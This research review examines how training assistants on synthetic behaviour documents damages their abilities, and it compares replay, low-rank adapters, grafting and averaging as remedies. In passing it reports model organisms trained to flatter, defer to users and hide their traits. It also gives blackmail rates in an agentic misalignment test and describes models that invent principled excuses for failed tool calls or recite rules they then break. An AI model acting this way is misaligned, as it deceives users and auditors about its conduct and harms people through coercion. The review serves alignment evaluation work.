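The researchers also read samples of the models' output and found two more specific faults. One was in reasoning. Some of the models came from assistants that write out their thinking in a marked block before they reply. One AuditBench model, trained to defer to users, used the block correctly every time before that training but only 56% of the time afterwards. In the other cases it filled the block with stray tokens or left out the markers. When the researchers forced the block to open properly, the model still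 seemed able to reason in it, so the damage was mostly to the format.

The other fault was leakage. The researchers collected 18,584 completions from document-trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, using prompts that didn't mention PRISM-4. About 15% of the completions referred to PRISM-4 or its fictional developer anyway. For example, when asked what inspired the author to write a book, the flattery model replied that it was PRISM-4's communication patterns. In a sample of 300 leaks, 41% had no connection with the prompt, which works out at roughly one in 16 of all completions. Slocum and colleagues used web pages and a tag to suppress the same side effect.

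Readers of the note objected to some of its conclusions. A member of the AuditBench team replied that they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a chat format without thinking markers, and that this probably explains the broken blocks. That seems right, and it makes the 56% figure weak evidence about documents. Another reader pointed out that an assistant should not be expected to predict web pages well, and that a model trained to flatter or write poetically will naturally follow precise instructions less often. They also thought the drop in MMLU was too small to matter.

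The leakage is harder to attribute to other causes, and it concerns documents directly. But the collection has no matched control trained on neutral documents. The AuditBench models were also trained not to confess, which could explain some of their lower scores for following instructions.

Baines and colleagues found milder changes when they ran very similar tests on GLM-4.5-Air, but they had applied the document phase before chat training and with replay. This suggests that a finished assistant may be easier to damage, but the two sets of models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that.

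*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that, in 33 altered models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, changes in internal activity on unrelated text revealed the subject of the training. These traces are not in themselves a loss of ability, but they may be related to the leakage.

Another possible source of damage is that the training text usually comes from a different model. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tests this on Qwen3.5-4B with two traits, concern for animals and self-preservation. GPT-4.1 wrote chat replies that showed each trait, and then either GPT-4.1 or Qwen itself rewrote them. The models trained on Qwen's rewrites kept more of their ability on the GPQA science questions but showed the trait less strongly. The effect remained with a stronger teacher than GPT-4.1, which suggests that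 the difference in style causes the harm. Synthetic documents could do similar damage, since another model usually writes them too, but the experiment used only chats.

### Telling restraint from lost ability

An assistant that can no longer use tools may look safer, because in tests such as the agentic misalignment scenario the harmful action is a tool call. Google DeepMind ran into this problem with models that started from a post-trained checkpoint, and had to work out whether a model was declining to make a tool call or could no longer make one.

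The model's explanation doesn't settle whether it was unwilling or unable to act. The team notes that a model that can't use its tools may invent a reason for not using them. It might write that forwarding a confidential file would be wrong, even though it would have failed to forward the file anyway.

The most useful extra measurement is a harmless version of the test, with the same email history, tools and number of steps, but in which the requested action is legitimate. If the original test gives the model a reason to send a confidential file to a competitor, the harmless version might have the company's lawyer ask for the same file. A model that has learned restraint will send the file only to the lawyer, whereas a model that has lost the ability to do the task will send it to neither.

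Suppose the original assistant takes the harmful action in a proportion $h_0$ of runs and completes the twin in a proportion $c_0$. After the phase it completes the twin in a proportion $c_1$. If lost ability were the only change, and it affected both tasks equally, the harmful rate should fall to about

$$h_{\text{expected}} = h_0 \times \frac{c_1}{c_0}$$

The next table applies this to three invented models that all look equally safe.

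| Model | Takes the harmful action | Completes the harmless twin | Harmful rate expected from lost ability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 60% | 95% | – |
| Model A | 15% | 94% | 59% |
| Model B | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Model C | 15% | 60% | 38% |

Model A has kept its ability to use the tool, so its improvement comes from restraint. Model B's whole improvement could come from losing that ability. Lost ability accounts for about 22 points of Model C's 45-point improvement, and restraint for the other 23.

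The formula works only if the twin takes as many steps as the harmful action. If a model's success rate on a single tool call falls from 98% to 80%, its chance of making three correct calls in a row falls from 94% to 51%. A twin that needed only one call would make the loss in a three-call harmful action look much smaller than it is. The estimate's precision also depends on the number of runs. With 100 runs of the twin, Model C's 60% has a 95% interval of about ±10 points, so the expected harmful rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 44%.

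A model could also fail the twin because it has become too cautious and refuses to send the lawyer the file. Researchers can distinguish refusal from lost ability by recording what the model did in each run. A well-formed tool call for another purpose, such as opening the relevant email or writing to a manager about the problem, shows that the model could use its tools in that run. An unreadable call, or a reply that describes an action without taking it, suggests that the model has lost ability.

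For runs that remain unclear, the researchers can put a few examples of correct tool calls in the prompt. If Model B then completes the twin 90% of the time and takes the harmful action 57% of the time, the model had lost only the tool-call format. That would be alarming, because any later finetuning on tool use could bring back the harmful behaviour along with the skill. Asking the model what it would do is a weaker check, since the models in Baines and colleagues' study could recite a rule and then break it.

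Google DeepMind's final results look more like Model A than Model B. Two of its four behaviour tests, the therapist test and the auditing test, involve no tools, so losing the ability to call tools could not explain the improvement on them. The mostly flat SWE-bench scores suggest that the models could still use tools in general, although repairing software differs from handling email. Results on a harmless version of the agentic misalignment test would be stronger evidence, both for Gemini and for the Qwen assistants that Li and colleagues trained on documents about self-preservation.

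## Methods that reduce the loss

If a late-stage phase weakens some of a model's abilities, developers can mix earlier training data into the phase, limit how the parameters change, or use grafting, which means training the base model on the documents and transferring the resulting change to the finished assistant. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from teaching models a subject or a language. Grafting is the main exception, because researchers have tested it directly on documents meant to change behaviour. It preserved more ability than ordinary training in some models, but in some it also weakened the intended behaviour.

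### Replay as a weighted sum of two losses

With replay, each training example comes from the old data with probability $p$ and from the new documents otherwise. On average, the model trains on

$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-p)\,L_{\text{new}} + p\,L_{\text{old}}$$

and its gradient is the same weighted sum. The invented two-parameter model from the discussion of forgetting shows the effect. Two steps on the new documents alone raised its old loss from 0 to 0.25 and lowered its new loss from 2.50 to 1.64. With half replay, the same amount of new data takes four steps, which raise the old loss to only 0.10 and lower the new loss to 1.79. So replay prevents about 60% of the damage and gives up about 17% of the learning.

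Replay has no restoring effect on the first step because the old gradient is still zero. Once the old loss has risen, the old gradient pushes $b$ back most strongly because the old loss is most sensitive to that parameter. By the fourth step, $b$ has almost stopped changing, while $a$ is still changing to fit the new documents.

Keeping all 500 million behaviour tokens requires $500/(1-p)$ million tokens in total. The last column instead shows a fixed total of 500 million.

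| Replay share | Replay tokens | Total tokens | Extra compute for the phase | Behaviour tokens if the total is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 million | 505 million | 1% | 495 million |
| 5% | 26 million | 526 million | 5% | 475 million |
| 50% | 500 million | 1 billion | 100% | 250 million |

Even the 50% share of old data takes little compute compared with pretraining. For Tice and colleagues' models, 500 million extra tokens are less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used in pretraining and midtraining. The harder problem for outside developers is getting the old data, since few companies release it.

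### How much replay a model needs

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested replay in runs with hundreds of billions of new tokens. They used 5% replay when the new data was another English collection and 25% when it was German. With the learning rate re-warmed and then decayed, the resulting models roughly matched the average performance of models retrained from scratch on all the data. They tested both datasets on models with 405 million parameters, and the English one also at 10 billion. They recommend trying several replay percentages on a small number of tokens, because the differences show up early.

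Behaviour phases are hundreds of times shorter, so Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, are a closer guide. They finetuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens and replay shares from zero to 5%. This formula predicted the loss on pretraining text afterwards, with an average error of about 0.5%:

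$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $D$ is the number of distinct new tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters, and the other constants depend on the kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with model size. Replay has the same effect on the middle term as multiplying the model's size by $1+Bp$, so it divides that term by $(1+Bp)^{\alpha}$. The fitted constants give these divisors:

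| New text | $B$ | $\alpha$ | Divisor at 1% replay | Divisor at 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 287 | 0.53 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| General web pages | 1,544 | 0.32 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Code from GitHub | 1,512 | 0.61 | 5.5 | 14 |
| Mathematics problems | 9,135 | 0.74 | 28 | 93 |

Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay is enough to prevent forgetting. This conclusion fits the mathematics problems well. For web pages, which behaviour documents resemble most, 1% replay removes only a little over half of the middle term, although training on web pages also causes less forgetting.

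Replay does not affect $E$, which is about 0.05 for nearly every kind of text and lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 5%. The researchers attribute $E$ to finetuning at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with, the re-warming effect that Gupta and colleagues found. A developer who adds replay therefore still has to choose the learning rate carefully.

In these experiments, replay hardly changed how well the models learned the new text, though they took longer to learn it. But a phase of 500 million tokens would be 17 times the size of the largest dataset tested, and the formula predicts only average loss.

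Replay can even improve learning of the target task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models of 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million came from the target task. To match finetuning with replay, ordinary finetuning would need 1.09 times as much target data for code, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.87 times for instruction following. In Llama 3.1 8B, replay improved accuracy on a web-navigation task by up to 4.5%, and on Basque common-sense questions by up to 2% after training on 200 million Basque tokens.

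Researchers who tested replay suggest that it steadies the first few steps and reduces overfitting to a small dataset. Behaviour phases may benefit less, because overfitting is less of a concern with hundreds of millions of varied tokens. The researchers measured only the target task, so their results are not evidence about forgetting.

Researchers have often mixed replay with behaviour documents, but the studies described so far did not vary the share of replay. Tice et al., O'Brien et al. and Baines et al. all used 50% in their main late-stage phases. This may have protected their models, but we can't tell by how much without a run at 5% or zero. It is also unclear whether replay weakens the behaviour, because Tice et al. changed both the share of behaviour documents and their timing at once.

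The kind of data replayed probably matters as much as its share of the training mix. Web pages contain few tool calls, so replaying them is unlikely to preserve tool use. For an assistant, the equivalent is to mix in ordinary chat data, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini.

### Early exposure compared with late replay

If replay makes late training safe, developers may not need to add the documents earlier. Kotha and Liang tested this by moving some of the target data into the main part of training. For code, late training with replay did as well as any schedule they tried. It achieved 67% of the possible gain for mathematics and 46% for instruction following.

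Experiments from March 2026 with a billion-parameter model gave stronger support for early exposure. The researchers pretrained the model on 200 billion tokens, using either general text alone or general text with a small share of specialist text, then finetuned every version on the specialist text. They used about 300 million tokens each of chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. Early exposure led to better predictions on the specialist text and less forgetting of general text. For music, they also tried 10% and 20% replay during finetuning. Replay slowed overfitting, but the models with early exposure did better at every replay share. Even without replay, they did better than models pretrained only on general text and finetuned with 10% replay.

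The early models had also trained on the music far more often. Music made up 2% of 200 billion tokens, so they trained on 4 billion tokens of it, or about 13 passes through the dataset, before finetuning began. When the music dataset had only 30 million tokens, repetition caused overfitting in long pretraining runs, and adding the music in the last 20 billion tokens worked better.

These experiments taught models subjects rather than values, and measured prediction loss. Learning music notation requires a model to represent something it has rarely seen, whereas pretraining text already contains plenty about honesty and kindness. The results are therefore a reason to test adding behaviour documents early, but Tice and colleagues' direct comparison is better evidence about whether doing so is necessary.

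### Low-rank adapters

An adapter limits how training can change a model. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, developers freeze each large matrix of parameters $W$ and learn a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the number in $W$. The correction can act in at most 16 independent directions, which should preserve more of the model's old behaviour. A higher rank allows more learning but usually more forgetting too.

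*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compares training adapters with training every parameter. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully trained model averaged 54.5% on tests of earlier abilities, and a model with a rank-256 adapter averaged 61.7%. After training on mathematical web text, most of it English prose, the scores were 61.3% and 61.6% respectively. The adapter therefore preserved more of the earlier abilities when the new text was very different from ordinary English, but made little difference with the mathematical text, which is closer to behaviour documents.

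Later results on adapters are mixed. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that adapters forgot less even when both methods learned the new task equally well, but forgot more than full training at high learning rates. Prashant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on facts about invented authors. An adapter learned the facts almost as well as full training (82.3% compared with 83.5%) and lost 7.4 points on general tests instead of 9.6. When Marek and colleagues finetuned a small model on mathematics, an adapter learned less and forgot more than full training.

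Developers can also penalise the changes to an adapter that matter most to old abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) uses a sample of old-style data to estimate which changes those are, and its penalty preserves about 4 points that an ordinary adapter loses. Lowering the learning rate is simpler, but it can prevent much of the intended learning. In Prashant and colleagues' experiment, it cut the average loss in Qwen3-4B to 1.5 points, but accuracy on the authors reached only 65.8%.

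None of these comparisons used behaviour documents. Li et al. and Slocum et al. trained adapters on synthetic documents, but neither group published a capability comparison with full training.

### Grafting the change onto a finished assistant

In grafting, developers train a copy of the base model on the documents, subtract the original base model's parameters, and add the difference to the assistant:

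$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + s\,(\theta_{\text{base, trained}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The strength $s$ is normally 1. If a parameter is 2.0 in the base model, 2.3 after training on the documents and 2.8 in the assistant, the grafted value is 3.1. Midtraining followed by post-training would produce the same value if post-training increased the parameter by 0.8 whether or not the model had seen the documents. That assumption can only be approximately true, but grafting lets developers test new documents without repeating post-training.

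The technique began as a way to transfer skills. According to *GIFT* (2026), earlier researchers used it to move instruction following onto models trained for other languages or subjects, and to carry skills from one version of Llama to the next. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) applied it to synthetic documents for four of the AuditBench behaviours, including concern for animal welfare and self-promotion. They trained adapters either on the assistant directly or on its base model for grafting. Their ability score averages science and general knowledge questions, instruction following and tool calls.

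| Model | Training | Behaviour | Ability | Decisiveness of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 24.5 | 80.7 | 65.3 |
| | Direct | 60.9 | 75.1 | 33.4 |
| | Grafted | 53.6 | 77.6 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 27.2 | 78.6 | 84.8 |
| | Direct | 74.6 | 72.7 | 41.6 |
| | Grafted | 42.5 | 72.8 | 73.3 |

In Qwen, grafting kept 80% of the behavioural change and reduced the loss of ability from 5.6 points to 3.1. In Llama, it produced only a third of the change and reduced ability as much as direct training did, although it preserved the model's preferences much better. The direct-training results also show that using an adapter does not by itself protect an assistant.

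Direct training also made the models more likely to treat fictional things as real, an effect the researchers call reality drift. The original Qwen assistant gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, compared with 55% after direct training and 25% after grafting. A special tag at the start of each document, like the one Slocum and colleagues used, removed much of this drift but lowered the behaviour score by about 10 points in grafted models and 13 in directly trained ones.

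The best capability result comes from an experiment that taught models false facts. The original Qwen assistant scored 78.9 on ability, the grafted model scored 78.1, and a directly trained model that held the false beliefs about as strongly scored 66.3. The graft's smaller loss therefore can't be explained by weaker learning. The result may not extend to teaching a set of values, which is a much broader target than a false fact.

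Nutter and colleagues also compared grafting with real midtraining. They trained every parameter of the Qwen3-14B base model on the animal-welfare documents with an equal amount of replay, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. They midtrained a matched control on ordinary text only. They then applied the documents to the control assistant, both directly and as a graft.

| Model | Behaviour | Average ability | GSM8K |
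|---|---|---|---|
| Matched control | 29 | 38 | 82% |
| Midtrained on the documents | 46 | 39 | 92% |
| Control assistant, trained directly | 66 | 38 | 3% |
| Control assistant, grafted | 72 | 42 | 65% |

The midtrained model is unusually good evidence that a phase can add behaviour without a loss on these measures, because it has a matched control and the researchers measured behaviour and ability in the same finished assistant. However, the post-training was small and the behaviour was narrow. The graft expressed the behaviour more strongly but lost 17 points on GSM8K and up to 11 points on tests of general knowledge and common sense. A developer who used the graft to predict the result of midtraining would have overestimated both the behaviour and the loss of ability. The directly trained model lost up to 21 points on the same general tests, which the average in the table leaves out. Its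 GSM8K score collapsed in both training runs.

In their experiment on values, the researchers used 120-billion-parameter Nemotron models that Cho and colleagues (2026) had midtrained on constitutional documents. Before post-training, the midtrained model never blackmailed anyone in the agentic misalignment test, while its control did so in 19% of runs. The midtrained model's rate rose to 31.5% after supervised finetuning and 32.5% after reinforcement learning, compared with 37% and 45% for the control. Grafting the change from midtraining onto the control assistant lowered its rate to 1.2% after supervised finetuning and 0.2% after reinforcement learning.

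The graft restored an effect that post-training had mostly removed, at least for models that receive no further training, but it made the model's preferences less decisive than the control's (54 compared with 62).

The same adapter can be grafted onto several versions of a model. An adapter trained on OLMo 3 32B before any instruction tuning did little harm to the consistency of the models' preferences when added to checkpoints from every later stage. On the final instruction-tuned version, direct training lowered the score on a harder version of MMLU by 4.6 points, while the graft did not lower it. However, the graft's behaviour score was 42.4, compared with 57.0 for direct training.

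Grafting works less well for chat data. Finetuning Qwen3-14B directly on bad medical advice in chat form made 15% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. A graft of the same training had almost no effect at normal strength and needed a strength of 3 to match direct finetuning. Developers who combine documents with chats about the same values may therefore need to finetune the model directly on the chats.

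Merging by averaging is a related option:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

*Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) averages base models and assistants in this way because instruction tuning may weaken knowledge from pretraining. When applied to a behaviour phase, averaging only scales down the whole change, so it cannot keep the behaviour while discarding the damage. Prashant and colleagues found that a version of averaging lowered scores on general tests by 15.7 points, more than ordinary finetuning did. They chose each method's settings for the best score on the new facts, so averaging would probably lose less with other settings.

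### Replay written by the model

A developer without the original training data can have the model write a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct nothing but the marker that begins a text, and it wrote passages resembling its pretraining data, such as the opening of a medical paper or a piece of Python. They then trained it on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and penalised changes in its predictions on those passages:

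$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_t p_{\text{before}}(t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(t)}{p_{\text{after}}(t)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $t$ and is zero when the predictions have not changed. The penalty is the average of this sum over positions in the text. It almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, and it worked equally well with passages from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. But ordinary next-token training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay at all, probably because the model had to learn yet another new kind of text. Borrowed web pages are therefore a risky substitute for an assistant's own training data unless the developer uses the penalty.

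*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) gives the most detailed before-and-after scores for a large assistant. Drayson trained an adapter on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter assistant, to add Welsh, knowledge of British customs and better use of a computer terminal. Replay made up 22% of the examples and about 10% of the tokens. The replay data combined chats and reasoning that the original model had written with some of Nvidia's own post-training data.

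| Test | Reasoning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | on | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | on | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | off | 79.9% | 81.0% |
| Following combined instructions (IFBench) | on | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| Terminal tasks | on | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| General knowledge in Welsh | off | 56.0% | 61.3% |
| Harmful tasks completed | on | 55.4% | 53.8% |

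The mathematics result is fairly precise, with an unpaired 95% interval from a loss of about 1.4 points to a gain of 2.3. The terminal result comes from 55 tasks, so its interval is about ±19 points. Drayson did not train the large model without replay, so replay's separate effect is unknown. The low learning rate and the adapter may also have helped.

In a trial on a 4-billion-parameter version, training without replay lowered the IFEval score from 88.7% to 86.1% and the GSM8K score from 85.8% to 81.7%. With self-written replay, IFEval fell only to 88.2%, but GSM8K fell to 81.1%. The replay consisted of general chats and instructions, so it may have protected only the skills it covered. Drayson also changed other settings between these runs, so they give only a rough idea of what replay contributed.

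Jupiter-N was trained on chats rather than documents, and Drayson did not test whether its cultural training changed its behaviour. Marek and colleagues tested only languages, mathematics and code. Self-generated replay could also interfere with training meant to change behaviour in a way that it doesn't with training on Welsh or Verilog. If the model's own passages include its old answers about shutdown or honesty, the penalty will train the model to keep them. Developers could filter out such passages, but they would then need to check that the new behaviour still carries over to ordinary conversations.

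### The methods side by side

The table below gives extra compute relative to a late-stage phase with no protection against capability loss. It leaves out the change to output embeddings that Han and colleagues tested, which did little for English abilities after English training.

| Method | Evidence on ability | Extra compute | Effect on the added behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old data | Good for subjects and languages; used with behaviour documents, but at one share | 1% to 100% of the phase | Unclear; heavy dilution may weaken it |
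| Earlier exposure | Less forgetting when the target is a subject | A new pretraining run | About equal to late training in one study, stronger in another |
| Low-rank adapter | Mixed for code, mathematics and facts; did not prevent losses in assistants trained on behaviour documents | None; needs less memory | Not compared with full training; often learns less in other tasks |
| Grafting | Tested on behaviour documents; ranges from almost no loss to as much as direct training | None; one graft can serve several checkpoints | Ranges from a third of the direct effect to slightly more than it |
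| Averaging | Poor in one test on new facts | Almost none | Weakens it along with the damage |
| Self-generated replay | Good for mathematics and code; promising for a large assistant that learned Welsh | Writing the passages and training on them | Untested; may preserve the old behaviour |
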